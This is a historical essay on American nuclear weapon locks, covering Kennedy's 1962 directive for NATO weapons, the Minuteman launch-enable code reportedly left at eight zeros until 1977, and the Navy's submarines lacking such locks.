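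Gilpatric explained that the United States had sold its allies the aircraft and missiles and could not refuse to supply the warheads. He admitted that this reversed the proper order. A State Department official warned that a refusal could bring charges of bad faith. Senator Henry Jackson thought that the shipments amounted to nuclear proliferation and would give the Europeans an excuse to neglect their conventional forces. Bundy answered that the United States had to hold NATO together in a single nuclear position, or the alliance might break up into national nuclear forces.

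Kennedy had barred two-stage weapons, the more powerful thermonuclear kind, from both American and allied aircraft on quick reaction alert. Committee members doubted that the United States should restrict its own aircraft. Bundy said that NATO forces with the same mission ought to have the same kinds of weapons, though he conceded that the principle was not absolute. The same disagreement over equal treatment soon arose over the locks.

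### Wiesner's five options

At the end of May Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, gave him a memorandum on what it would take to fit locks to American nuclear weapons overseas. It is among the papers of the White House on the decision. Wiesner first asked Kennedy to decide what the locks were for, and he listed four possible purposes in order of technical difficulty:

1. stopping "an individual psychotic" from using a weapon;
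2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. preventing American or allied forces from using weapons without authority during high tension or actual combat;
4. making sure that an organized group or a foreign power that seized a weapon could not use it.

He thought that existing procedures already partly met the first purpose. The available locks could not fully meet the fourth, which would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. He left the legal question aside as outside his review. For the other two purposes, he thought the locks would give "further and probably decisive protection" against a disturbed individual and would certainly deter unauthorized use by troops in a crisis or a battle.

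The AEC had estimated the cost and duration of five programs, each wider than the last.

| Option | Weapons that would get locks | Finished by | Total cost | Spending in fiscal year 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Turkey and Italy, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick reaction alert (four aircraft per squadron) | June 1963 | $2.9 million | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British aircraft and missiles based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million | $7.8 million |
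| III | All weapons for allied forces | December 1963 | $10.2 million | $8.7 million |
| IV | As III, plus American forces' weapons committed to NATO, except those on American aircraft and missiles based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million | $10.7 million |
| V | As IV, plus those based in Britain and those for carrier aircraft in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million | $10.7 million |

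Extending the locks from all allied weapons to American forces' weapons as well would cost $13.2 million more and take eight months longer. The last step, from option IV to option V, was the most expensive, at $8.2 million, but added nothing to the first year's spending. Wiesner concluded that the cost was small and that Kennedy could decide on policy grounds alone.

Two practical objections remained. The first was that equipment rushed into service might make the weapons less reliable. Wiesner replied that the locks were simple and that it was "generally agreed" they would not reduce reliability. The second was that a weapon would be useless if the code did not arrive. Wiesner called this a problem of communications and management, which the armed forces could make simple or complicated depending on where they kept the codes. He wrote that the simplest procedure should work wherever a headquarters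 could send a "go code", and any control system presumably needed that ability.

The argument is sound for a crew that would have waited for an order anyway, because if headquarters can send the order, it can send four digits with it. If it can send neither, the crew should not be firing. The argument does not cover Eisenhower's advance instructions of 1959, which were for occasions when no order could get through. Wiesner answered that in such an emergency Kennedy could release the codes to the custodians in the field. That was a real concession to the officers, but it would remove the locks' control when front-line troops were under the greatest pressure to fire.

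Wiesner also recommended building a better electronic lock into all future weapons, so that a president would always have the option of using the lock. He urged research on weapons that would destroy themselves if someone tampered with them.

The plan left out the Davy Crockett, a very small nuclear weapon for front-line infantry and the one weapon for which the program had no lock. Wiesner explained that it was a hard case because it was small and troops might deploy it so far forward. Rusk had noted in his draft letter the previous autumn that it was useful only in the hands of front-line forces. It was therefore close to the worst case that Norstad had described, a weapon held by troops whom the enemy might overrun within minutes.

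### Why Kennedy chose the widest option

On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose Option V in National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160). He committed the government to procure locks for all nuclear weapons "now dispersed and to be dispersed to NATO commands", for both American and allied forces. He told McNamara to submit a schedule for installing them and the AEC to begin urgent research on more capable locks.

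Kennedy did not give his reasons in the directive, but several are plausible. Wiesner had made the widest option look cheap. Locking only allied weapons would also have signaled that the United States distrusted its allies in particular, a month after Bundy had defended equal treatment for NATO forces with the same mission. In the directive, Kennedy asked McNamara to consult Rusk about the political problems of having some weapons assigned to American forces and others to allies. He may also have wanted to restrain American officers too.

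Bellovin argues that, "contrary to popular belief", the first locks were not meant to stop rogue American officers. He takes that danger seriously, quoting a general who worried about the stability of General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, but he thinks foreign access was the more pressing concern. He adds that weapons the enemy might capture also needed protection. He had seen only a censored copy of Wiesner's memorandum, and he guessed that the missing Option I covered weapons in a few particular countries. The fuller text partly supports him. Option I named Turkey and Italy, the hosts of the Jupiters, but it also covered bombs on allied alert aircraft wherever they were. These warheads were first in line for locks, and they were the ones allies were closest to being able to use.

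Other evidence suggests that concern about American officers helped motivate the locks. Wiesner's third purpose expressly covered unauthorized use "by our own or allied military forces". Partridge had brought up the locks while discussing orders to American field commanders. In the State Department record of February 1961, an official named Stern said that worry about command and control in the United States had led to the permissive link and to arrangements for raising the level of command at which SAC and the Atlantic command could act. He suggested applying the same principles to NATO Europe, so on his account the concern with American forces came before the concern with the allies.

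The locks' supporters had different purposes. The Joint Committee, which had promoted the locks since 1960, wanted protection against allies, spies and thieves. Holifield said it wanted them as a guard against saboteurs and not as a "fail safe type of thing". Wiesner, Partridge and Stern were also concerned with American forces. The choice of Option V does not show which purpose Kennedy himself had in mind, since the need to treat allies equally would have led to the same choice. The written statements of purpose are better evidence, and they show that by 1962 the White House's case for the locks included restraining American troops in a crisis.

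### The Joint Chiefs object

On 18 September 1962 the committee questioned General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the JCS, who was about to replace Norstad in Europe. Holifield told him that the AEC and the laboratories "went a little bit further than we had anticipated". The committee now feared that locks on weapons aboard American ships, or otherwise entirely in American hands, served no purpose and might interfere with the weapons' use. It also worried that the government would put locks on every type of weapon before anyone had experience operating the locks.

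Lemnitzer agreed with almost all of this. He said that the Joint Chiefs understood the locks, accepted that they were useful in some places, and wanted to stop other nationals from misusing American weapons. But they did not want to rush to put locks on weapons strictly in American custody, and perhaps did not want locks on those weapons at all. In a nuclear war, he said, communications would be "tenuous", and a hastily introduced lock could in effect disarm American troops if an explosion destroyed a headquarters or a message failed to arrive.

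The generals and the congressmen had reached the same position for different reasons. Holifield was mainly concerned with the law on custody, which weapons on American ships did not put at risk, while Lemnitzer was mainly concerned with the ability to fire. Both would have been content with something like Option III, which applied only to allied forces.

NSAM 160 covered only weapons dispersed to NATO commands, not General Power's bombers and missiles in the United States, so SAC had less at stake in this dispute than the Joint Chiefs' objections might suggest. But the precedent mattered to every service, because if the Army accepted locks in Germany, the Air Force and the Navy would find it harder to argue that locks made weapons unusable.

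The Joint Chiefs carried out the directive despite their objections. Lemnitzer (1962), in *Joint Chiefs of Staff Briefing NATO Nuclear Capabilities and Problem Areas*, sent Bundy the scripts of briefings the Joint Staff had given him on 8 September. The Joint Chiefs had submitted an installation schedule on 11 August. The briefers also described work that answered the complaint about communications more directly than Wiesner had. In line with Kennedy's wishes, McNamara had ordered a study of every link between the headquarters in Europe and each nuclear site. The headquarters was also to send simulated release messages without warning to test whether they reached the weapons, and to report what needed fixing. The staff expected results by 1 October.

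These tests were a good way to measure the risk that worried Lemnitzer. If most of the drill messages arrived, a lock would add little danger of a failed order, and if they did not, the system was already unreliable without one. Holifield's complaint about telephone lines had been true before anyone fitted a lock, and Lemnitzer told him in September that private communications would be working within a few months.

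Two Sandia technicians joined a survey of NATO weapon systems, which led Sandia to develop a new kind of lock in six weeks and demonstrate it at the Pentagon that summer.

### How the allies responded

The allies had little power to refuse the locks. The United States owned the warheads and American troops guarded them, so an ally could neither inspect a warhead nor veto a switch inside it. The American records contain far more worry about how the allies would react than evidence that any of them objected.

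The allies asked for a larger part in decisions. The National Security Archive notes that the Italian government wanted "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its territory. A lock whose code Americans held secured the American veto but gave the host government none, even though a host country had its own reason to fear a weapon that someone else might fire from its soil.

Allied commanders mainly wanted the warheads. For them the locks were part of a bargain they may not have knowingly made. Kennedy had held back the warheads while American control was weak, and the prospect of locks made it easier for him to release them. The briefing of May 1962 also shows how awkward the existing arrangements were. A committee aide asked whether the government would publish its concept of custody for aircraft on alert, and officials replied that releasing more details would be undesirable at least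 until the locks had made American custody more effective. They expected the locks to give them a system they could describe in public.

In September, Holifield raised another reason for the alliance to want the locks. A few weeks earlier, gunmen had fired on President de Gaulle's car, and one bullet had passed within inches of his head. Holifield wondered who would govern France if such an attack succeeded. An allied government could be reliable one year and lose control of its army the next, but a lock would still work whoever was in charge.

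### When the locks were finished

Wikipedia's article on permissive action links says the European program was completed in September 1962 at a cost of $23 million. That date cannot be right, because on 8 September the Joint Staff told Bundy that McNamara was still considering the installation schedule and would soon send his recommendations to Kennedy, and that installation was to start in October. Ten days later Holifield said the administration had requested a supplementary appropriation of $23.3 million to develop and produce the locks. That is almost exactly the price of Option V, which Wiesner expected to take until August 1964. Someone probably paired the cost of the whole program with the date of the request.

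During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had no locks, although they had been due to get them first. The Joint Chiefs ordered the American commander to destroy the missiles, which belonged to Turkey, rather than let anyone launch them without Kennedy's explicit permission. That order depended on American troops acting in time against an ally's forces, an improvised safeguard like the one the sentry on the runway had proposed in 1960.

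The government gave Project PAL the highest national priority on 22 March 1963, according to The President and the Bomb (2018), an online collection of documents on presidential control of nuclear weapons. Another document in the collection shows that on 13 November 1963 Kennedy approved a procedure for writing nuclear safety rules and asked for a summary of the procedures for the locks. These dates are consistent with Wiesner's estimate of August 1964, but they do not prove that the Pentagon met it.

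Evidence from the next decade suggests that some weapons still lacked locks. In April 1967 Greek colonels seized power in a country where the United States kept nuclear weapons. This was the kind of revolt Holifield had imagined, though the plotters' target was the government and not the weapons. In 1974 two members of NATO, presumably Greece and Turkey after the Turkish invasion of Cyprus, fought each other. Thomas Reed, who became secretary of the Air Force soon afterwards, later wrote that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger learned during the crisis that many tactical nuclear weapons had no PALs and that some military commanders in the two countries wanted the weapons. Fitting locks to all the weapons took two more years.

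It is unclear how this happened. The Pentagon may never have finished the original program, or it may have finished it and then sent newer weapons to Europe without locks, although NSAM 160 also covered weapons "to be dispersed". Reed's account concerns tactical weapons in general, so some of the unlocked ones may have been outside NATO Europe. In any case, twelve years after Kennedy ordered locks for every weapon in NATO, the defense secretary did not know which weapons had them until Greece and Turkey were fighting.

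Wiesner had meant the mechanical combination locks only as an interim measure, yet according to Bellovin, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks in 1981. Better locks had existed for years, and price does not seem to explain the delay. Bellovin puts the cost of a Category D lock at $50,000 in 1984, so 1,000 would have cost $50 million, a small part of the defense budget of the time. The harder part was probably fitting the new locks to existing weapons. Where a bomb could not easily take the new switch, it may have been simpler to wait until a new weapon replaced it.

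According to Wikipedia, the last of the mechanical locks went out of service in 1987. Bellovin says only that they were in use "at least as recently as 1987", and he seems to rely on Stein and Feaver's book, which came out that year. A book published in 1987 could not show whether the locks stayed in service after that, so the last ones may have been retired somewhat later. By either account, Wiesner's interim measure lasted about a quarter of a century.

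## The Air Force and the Minuteman launch codes

Kennedy's directive of June 1962 applied to weapons for NATO but not to the Minuteman, an intercontinental missile that the Air Force was about to bring into service. The first Minutemen went on alert that October, during the Cuban missile crisis, and the force grew to 1,000 by the late 1960s. The missiles were in silos in the United States and had American crews, so the law on custody was not a reason to lock them. A lock would mainly restrain the Strategic Air Command's own officers.

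### How a crew launched a Minuteman

The two officers on duty in each underground launch control center were responsible for ten missiles. Five centers made up a squadron, and each could also launch the squadron's other forty missiles if an attack destroyed the other centers.

According to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, an order to launch began with an alarm and a coded message over a loudspeaker. The officers checked that the message was authentic, unlocked a small red safe and took out two keys. They strapped themselves into their chairs, read the code letters back to each other and turned their keys at the same time. The key switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. The missiles did not launch until a second "vote" arrived from another launch center or an airborne command post. Gas generators then pushed open the silos' 80-ton doors. The crew's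 task took less than five minutes.

The crew had to enable the missiles before turning the keys, or the missiles would not respond to the key turn. Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article about the present system, quotes an officer who compares enabling to cocking a pistol. A launch-enable code is used at this step, and it unlocks the missile but not the warhead. If the crew has to get the code from headquarters, it cannot launch on its own initiative, no matter how many other crews agree to help.

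Without such a code, a launch needed only agreement among crews. As far as the voting rules went, any two of a squadron's five crews, four officers in all, could have launched its fifty missiles. The 1,000 missiles made up twenty squadrons, each with ten possible pairs of crews, so on any day there were 200 such pairs. A third crew might have tried to block a launch. In the present system, though, several centers together can override a single center that blocks a launch, so that one crew cannot prevent an attack the president has ordered.

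A launch may have required fewer than four officers. Bruce Blair, who served as a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later became a leading researcher on nuclear command, describes an exception to the two-vote rule in *Mad Fiction* (2014). A single crew's vote starts a timer. When the timer runs out, at least thirty minutes later, the whole squadron launches unless another surviving crew has vetoed the vote. This would allow one crew to launch the missiles if the enemy had destroyed the other four centers. At first the crews could set the timer themselves. A later modification took that ability away but kept the timer, so two officers could still launch fifty missiles if no other crew vetoed the launch in time.

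### General Power and his weapons

McNamara later said he had considered locks on the Minuteman essential to strict central control and to preventing an unauthorized launch. The obvious danger was a disturbed or disloyal crew, but some officers also worried about General Power, the head of SAC.

General Horace Wade, who had served under Power, later recalled worrying that Power "was not stable". Power controlled a great many weapons and could launch them under certain conditions. Wade said that SAC could do a lot in those days, and "it was in his hands, and he knew it". He was describing the time before there was "real positive control". Some writers who quote him take this phrase to mean PALs, which is doubtful because Wainstein and colleagues record that SAC was already using "positive control" in the 1950s for its system of directing bombers in flight.

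According to Blair, Power believed without question that he had inherited from General LeMay the authority to send the launch order if he lost contact with Kennedy. He had reason to, since Eisenhower's advance instructions of 1959 had gone to the head of SAC. Kennedy's advisers wanted to end the practice, but Kennedy worried about his standing at the Pentagon if he overruled a general as revered as Eisenhower. Blair thinks that during the Cuban missile crisis the country came closer to a nuclear strike ordered by Power than anyone realized. He cites SAC's many communications failures in those weeks but no document showing that Power considered a strike, so this is an informed judgment.

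A launch-enable code held at SAC headquarters would have stopped a rogue crew but not General Power, who was in charge there. Restraining him required someone outside SAC to hold the code, but that arrangement was the most likely to leave SAC without it after an attack.

### The fear that the code would not arrive

SAC had good reason to doubt its communications. In 1960 it judged them highly vulnerable and had begun to plan airborne command posts that could take over after an attack. One of these aircraft, code-named Looking Glass, was soon airborne around the clock. Blair served in the Looking Glass unit in the early 1970s and recalls that nobody there had much confidence that the aircraft would survive or that its radios could reach all the crews. A nuclear explosion high above the country would have produced an electromagnetic pulse that might have destroyed the aircraft's electronics.

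SAC also put radio transmitters in place of warheads on six Minuteman missiles in Missouri. A launch crew would record themselves reading the attack order and fire the missile, which would broadcast the recording from high above the earth. The system was meant as a backup in case the Looking Glass aircraft failed, but the crew first had to receive the order, most likely from Looking Glass.

Washington was the weakest point in the system for ordering a launch. President Reagan wrote in his memoirs that missiles from Soviet submarines off the coast could reach it in about six minutes. Declassified studies that Blair discusses concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the country's leaders and cut their means of sending launch orders. An officer who had read such studies could reasonably expect a code held only in Washington to be lost in the first minutes of a war.

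The objection is weaker when the launch order includes the code. Jerome Wiesner had made this point about the weapons in Europe, and it also applies to a Minuteman crew, which had to receive an authentic order before doing anything. Blair (2015) mentions that an order containing the unlock code is about as long as a tweet, which was then limited to 140 characters.

Suppose one character in a thousand arrives garbled. An order of 132 characters has a 12.4 percent chance of containing an error, and adding an eight-digit code raises the chance to 13.1 percent. If headquarters sends the order three times, the chance that no copy arrives intact rises only from 0.19 to 0.22 percent. The code therefore adds little risk of a garbled order if the sender has it. The serious risk is that the person left to give the order, such as a general in an aircraft acting on advance authority after the president's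 death, does not have the code. SAC could remove that risk by giving the code to its commanders, but civilians would then have no technical check on them.

### The decision of August 1963

The Pentagon considered a lock for the Minuteman. In a memorandum of 10 August 1963, *Permissive link for Minuteman*, the U.S. Department of Defense (1963) put off any decision until officials had received and considered a feasibility report. This was fourteen months after Kennedy had ordered locks for NATO and about ten months after the first Minutemen went on alert. The memorandum's title uses the early name for PALs, so the habit of calling the Minuteman lock a PAL began inside the Pentagon.

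The installation of the locks is harder to date. McNamara recalled that he personally saw to it that they were installed. If his memory was right, the Air Force installed them between August 1963 and early 1968, when he left office. The earliest firm evidence is a picture of a "launch enable panel" with eight small number wheels, in a Minuteman manual with revisions effective in June 1973. The manual first appeared in June 1969, but the picture could have been added in any of its 34 sets of changes.

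### Eight zeros

In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) recounts asking McNamara in January 2004 what he had believed about the Minuteman locks in the 1960s. McNamara answered confidently that he had made sure of them. Blair then told him that SAC had installed the locks and set them all to zeros, so every crew knew the combination. McNamara replied that he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged" and demanded to know who had authorized it.

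Blair based the claim on his own service. The National Park Service confirms that he served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974 and was a launch officer for ten Minuteman II missiles, with backup responsibility for forty more. He wrote that crews following the launch checklist had to check the panel to make sure nobody had accidentally dialed in any digit other than zero. In his view, SAC worried much less about an unauthorized launch than about a safeguard that might interfere with an authorized one.

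His account of SAC's motive is consistent with what else is known about the command, but he cited no SAC order or memorandum explaining the choice. Accounts that date the zeros from 1962 put them too early, because in August 1963 the Defense Department had not yet decided whether to have a lock. The zeros could not have been in use until the panels arrived.

Blair's account of the early 1970s does not rest on his memory alone. In 2015 he quoted the manual in force from June 1973, in which the number wheels "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions. That line leaves open whether crews replaced the zeros with a secret code in war, but Blair also cited the launch checklist in the same manual. The fifth step was for a crew member to turn the enable switch, and there was no earlier step for entering a code. A crew following the checklist would therefore have enabled its missiles with the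 wheels still at zero.

Bellovin did not dispute Blair's story, but he objected to Blair calling the lock a PAL, because it controlled the missile. He wrote that he was "not particularly surprised" by the zeros, given the Pentagon's great fear of locks failing at the wrong moment.

His correction bears on whether SAC disobeyed Kennedy. The subtitle of Blair's column, *The Case of the Missing "Permissive Action Links"*, suggests that SAC had evaded Kennedy's 1962 directive. The directive covered only weapons for NATO commands, so SAC did not violate its terms by setting the codes to zeros. But SAC defeated the lock that McNamara believed he had installed, and it apparently did not tell him.

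### What the Air Force denied

Blair's story spread widely in late 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Air Force whether it was true. The magazine *Foreign Policy* made the reply public in January 2014. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), the Air Force named Blair as the source of the claim and told the committee that a code of eight zeros had "never been used to enable a MM ICBM", meaning a Minuteman missile. Blair quotes the same sentence with "enable or launch" instead of "enable".

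The sentence may be a narrower denial than it sounds, depending on the meaning of several words. If "used" refers to real events, the sentence could mean only that no crew ever enabled a missile for war with zeros, which is true because no crew ever launched one in war. If the Air Force wrote the words "or launch", it was denying something Blair had not claimed, since he had written that the zeros unlocked the missiles and that the crews still had to turn their keys.

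The Air Force and Blair may disagree mainly about what counts as the "code." According to the 1973 manual, turning the enable switch made a "secure code for enable command" available to the panel that sent the command to the missiles. SAC's official history for 1977, which Blair quotes, describes a plan for "removing the launch enable code" from the launch centers. Both phrases suggest that the centers' equipment already stored a secret code, and that setting the wheels to eight zeros let the switch release it. If so, the Air Force could truthfully deny that the zeros were the enable code, even though a crew needed only the zeros and the switch, as Blair reported. This is an inference from a few phrases, and confirming it would require the wiring diagrams.

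On either reading, the Air Force's sentence does not answer Blair's main point, that before 1977 a crew could enable its missiles without receiving anything secret from outside. An earlier manual with a step for entering a code from headquarters would have refuted him. By Blair's account, the Air Force instead gave Congress a picture of a newer panel and said the newer procedure was in force during the 1970s and later decades. That is accurate for the last years of the 1970s, but the committee had asked about 1962 to 1977.

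Blair accused the Air Force of misleading Congress and argued that it had done so before. In 1962 it had described the Minuteman's safety as perfect. But according to the crew checklist from December of that year, after one kind of alarm about half the conditions for a launch had already been met, and a single further fault could start the countdown. Recalibrating the missile would hold off a launch for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, Blair says, SAC could only send a security team to park a truck on the silo's lid, with the gears in neutral, and hope the truck would fall in and crush the missile if the lid opened. The example is relevant to the Air Force's candor but not to the zeros, since a faulty missile is a different problem from a disobedient crew.

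### Installing a lock and using it

The Minuteman force had locks, as McNamara believed, but he was wrong to conclude that they restrained anyone. Launch crews carefully checked the lock panel to make sure that its wheels were still at zero, which kept the lock open. A defense secretary might see a count of installed panels, but that count would have been the same whether the wheels were at zero or at a secret number.

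A lock restrains a crew only if the crew lacks something it needs to open it. With the wheels at zero, either there was no secret code or the equipment stored one that the crew could release by turning a switch. The manual that gave the setting was unclassified, so an official who knew what to look for could have found this out. But few civilians looked closely at SAC's procedures, and SAC did not encourage them to. Blair writes that SAC did not let even the senior civilians who worked on the nuclear war plan examine the "black book", the president's guide to his strike options, until Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, insisted.

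SAC's bombs also had PALs, which were locked in storage to guard against theft. When crews loaded the bombs onto bombers on alert, they set the PALs to zero and relied on another coded switch, in the cockpit, which controlled the bomb bay and guarded against a crew acting without orders. An open PAL was therefore not always a sign of evasion. The Minuteman, however, had no second lock to take over when the crew left the panel at zero. The two-person rule and the launch votes remained, but both depended on other members of the same force refusing to go along.

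### How the zeros ended

Blair spent several years trying to persuade the Air Force to use the locks. After leaving the service in 1974, he wrote to it and then worked through members of Congress, warning that terrorists might seize a launch center. In 1977 he and Garry Brewer published an article on the terrorist threat to nuclear programs. Its first recommendation was to activate the locks, and SAC did so that year. Bellovin credits the article for the change, calling the official reaction "apparently swift".

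According to SAC's own history, another reason was that SAC wanted to save money by cutting the number of Minuteman crews, under a program named Rivet Save. Crews had worked tours of 36 to 40 hours, alternating between shifts underground and rest in a building above. The National Park Service quotes a former missile officer who remembers the long tours as draining and says that crews were not allowed to sleep during their eight hours below. In July 1977 the Air Force replaced these tours with a single 24-hour shift. Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting* reports that the number of crew members fell by a third and that one officer could now sleep in the launch center while the other stayed on watch.

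Officially letting crew members sleep on duty was a problem for the two-person rule, which depended on two alert officers watching each other. Blair says that crews had been sleeping on duty for years and that the Air Force had ignored it, but an official policy needed a substitute safeguard. According to the history, SAC first had to end the launch center's "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code from the center. It would then install a new panel that could enable the missiles only after the crew received an unlock code in the launch order.

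The manual of 1 March 1978 reflects the change. The normal setting of the wheels was now a repeated "P7" instead of zeros, and a new step required a crew member to enter the unlock code before turning the enable switch. Blair says this was the first mention of unlock codes in a series of manuals going back to 1962.

| Step | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department puts off a decision on a Minuteman lock | 10 August 1963 | The department's memorandum |
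| Air Force installs the first panels | Unknown, but no later than June 1973 | Picture in the Minuteman manual; McNamara's memory points to early 1968 or before |
| Wheels at zero, with no step for entering a code | June 1973 | Manual and launch checklist, which Blair quotes |
| Crews begin single 24-hour shifts | July 1977 | National Park Service |
| SAC begins removing the enable code from the launch centers | 1977 | SAC's official history, which Blair quotes |
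| Checklist includes entering an unlock code | 1 March 1978 | Revised manual, which Blair quotes |

The staffing explanation is better documented than the claim that the article prompted the change, and a program that altered panels, crew schedules and manuals must have been in preparation before the article appeared. Blair's earlier letters could still have helped by making the weakness harder to ignore, though in his own 2015 account he explained the change by the staffing program. If that account is right, SAC gave up the zeros after a decade or so because a working lock would now let it run the same missiles with fewer people. The risk of unauthorized launch had existed all along without persuading SAC to make the change.

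SAC also kept the launch capabilities it cared about most. The single-vote timer remained, so one surviving crew with the order and the code could still launch all fifty of its squadron's missiles. An airborne command post could also launch them.

It is less clear whether the new code restrained SAC's generals. In 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *'Peace Through Deterrence' in Underground Bunkers* reported that crews had to dial a 16-digit code that only the president or his successors had. That is hard to reconcile with the advance authority that several presidents gave to senior officers, since a general could have ordered a launch but crews without the code could not have carried it out. If SAC's commanders held the code so that they could use this authority, the 1977 change solved the problem of rogue crews but did little to address Wade's concern.

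## The Navy and missile submarines

After SAC put a working code into its Minuteman panels in 1977, missile submarines were the one large American nuclear force that could still fire without a code from outside, and they remained so for another twenty years. By 1988 they carried about half of the country's strategic warheads, according to one of two opposing articles on submarine communications that the U.S. Naval Institute (1988) published. In February 1990 the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Asks U.S.-Soviet 'Fail-Safe Review' to Avert an Unwarranted Missile Launch* (1990) reported that only the Navy had not introduced PALs on its nuclear weapons.

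Some naval weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, did have PALs. The Navy saw no need for locks at sea, so it activated them only when the weapons came ashore, where outsiders might reach them.

### Launching a missile before October 1997

Mel Lyman, a retired Navy captain who managed a weapons safety program at the Applied Physics Laboratory, described the launch procedure in an article for the Naval Submarine League. He wrote it partly to correct the film *Crimson Tide*, in which a submarine's captain and his second-in-command fight over whether they still have permission to fire.

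A launch order reaches a submarine as an emergency action message. The same message goes to bombers, silos and submarines, because a president facing a surprise attack might have time to approve only one message. The crew decodes it to learn which forces are to fire, at which targets and when. The message also contains a value that must exactly match a sealed authenticator that two people on board control together.

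Before October 1997, the captain could order a launch if the message was in the exact format, decoded correctly, had a matching authenticator and made sense in the circumstances. The last test was a matter of judgment. He then announced over the loudspeakers that the release of nuclear weapons had been directed, and the executive officer, his second-in-command, made a similar announcement over a separate telephone system. The missile technicians had to hear both announcements before they could comply. Drills use different words so that nobody hears the real announcement during training.

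Near the end of the launch procedure, the weapons officer fires the missiles with a key that looks like a black joystick. PBS NewsHour saw the key during a drill aboard the USS Pennsylvania, where the crew simulated launching three missiles.

The captain also had his own key, kept in the same two-person safe as the authenticators, for a control called the Captain's Indicator Panel. The crew therefore had everything it physically needed to launch. The crew used the authenticators to check whether an order was genuine, but the missiles would have fired without that check.

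### Submarines out of contact

The Navy said that extra locks were unnecessary and would weaken deterrence. The case for the second claim begins with the difficulty of reaching submarines by radio, since seawater blocks most signals. Very low frequency signals reach only about 30 feet down, so a submarine that stays submerged has to slow down and trail a long antenna near the surface. The Navy had told congressional auditors that its big shore transmitters would have little or no endurance in a nuclear war. That would leave a small number of relay aircraft to send the orders. An extremely low frequency system reached normal patrol depths but was so slow that it served mainly as a "bellringer" to tell crews to come up and listen.

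Submarines also avoid transmitting, because a transmission can reveal where they are. A crew that received a damaged code could not easily ask for another copy. One Trident submarine carried about 192 warheads, and a single missing code could prevent the crew from launching any of them.

Jerome Wiesner's 1962 reply about the weapons in Europe also applies to submarines. A submarine that could not receive a code could not receive an order either, and its crew had no permission to fire without an order. Even without a lock, a damaged message could prevent a launch, since a careful crew would not fire if one character of the authentication value was wrong.

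In the U.S. Naval Institute's other article, Rear Admiral W. J. Holland rejected the idea that submarines were out of touch. He wrote that submarines on alert were in constant communication with the national command system and began to receive an order before the Minuteman launch centers did. He added that submarines had less need for speed than other forces because an enemy could not find and destroy them, so a president could use them whenever he chose.

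Holland was defending the submarines' communications, not discussing locks, but his argument weakens the case against requiring a code. If submarines can safely wait for a launch order, they can also wait for a code sent with it. If the communication links were instead as fragile as his critics thought, leaving the missiles unlocked would not have made the links more reliable.

The remaining risk, which SAC had also faced with the Minuteman, was that a commander acting on advance authority might not have the code to send.

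### The crew as a safeguard

The Navy's better argument was that a submarine launch was so complex, and needed so many people, that a PAL would be redundant. According to Lyman, the submarine force made this argument successfully for years. Two officers could launch Minuteman missiles from a small underground room. On a submarine, a captain who wanted to start a war would have to persuade or deceive his executive officer, the people who checked the launch message and the technicians who prepared and fired the missiles, any of whom could refuse.

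Civilian critics replied that a crew with working missiles could launch them if enough of its members agreed to. Everyone needed for a launch was on board. No one in Washington held anything the crew needed, and no other submarine had a vote, whereas other crews had a vote in a Minuteman launch.

Requiring many people to take part also gives less protection than it seems to, because they do not all judge the order for themselves. A technician who hears the captain and the executive officer announce a nuclear release has been trained to believe them. In an invented example, a launch needs twelve people, and each has a one in ten chance of going along with an improper order. If all twelve decide independently, the chance that they all go along is 0.1¹², or one in a trillion. If the other ten follow the two officers, the chance is 0.1², or one in a hundred. The true figure for a submarine would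 lie somewhere between the two.

A convincing forged order would be worse still, because if the captain and executive officer believed it, the crew's discipline would help to carry it out. A large crew is a much better safeguard against one rogue officer than against a false order.

The Navy also screened crew members for reliability, but a certified crew could still include unreliable people. In July 1989, a fire-control technician from the Trident submarine Alaska, whom the Navy had certified for work with nuclear weapons, murdered an elderly couple in their home. He acted alone and ashore, so the case provides little evidence about whether a whole crew would join an unauthorized launch.

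### Weapons out of foreign reach

The Navy could also point out that the original reason for locks did not apply to it. Congress had wanted them because foreign pilots sat in aircraft loaded with American bombs. A missile submarine had an American crew, no host government could seize it, and no army could overrun it. In 1962, Chet Holifield and General Lemnitzer had both doubted that weapons aboard American ships needed locks. Kennedy's order nevertheless covered the weapons of naval attack aircraft on carriers in European waters, OpEdNews notes.

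Critics could accept all of this and still argue for locks on submarines, because Wiesner's case for locks had also covered unauthorized use by American troops. Once SAC began using a code in silos in the American Midwest, the lack of foreign access could no longer explain why submarines had no code. The only important difference left between silos and submarines was the size of the crew.

The White House directive *United States Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (1987), signed by President Reagan, still left the Navy room to resist. It called for positive measures to control all nuclear weapons, "strategic and non-strategic", and to prevent their use without the president's authority. But the measures also had to be "consistent with operational requirements", and the declassified text does not order coded locks for submarines, so an admiral could read it as support for the existing procedures.

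### The Fail-Safe and Risk Reduction review

In February 1990 Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, called for a review of the safeguards against accidental and unauthorized launches. He told the Los Angeles Times that the danger of war had fallen but that, in his opinion, the danger of such a launch had not. He wanted the Pentagon to run the review with experts who were not responsible for the weapons' safety, and he threatened to organize one through the Senate if the Pentagon refused. He also worried about Soviet safeguards and hoped President Bush would challenge the Soviet Union to do the same.

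Barry Blechman, who directed the Henry L. Stimson Center, a Washington research organization, thought the review should concentrate on the Navy. He called its lack of PALs "an outrage".

Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up the Federal Advisory Committee on Nuclear Fail-Safe and Risk Reduction under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. Her deputy was a retired admiral, R. L. J. Long. The committee was already doing research in November 1991 and produced its final report in 1992, though Lyman gives 1992 as the year it was created.

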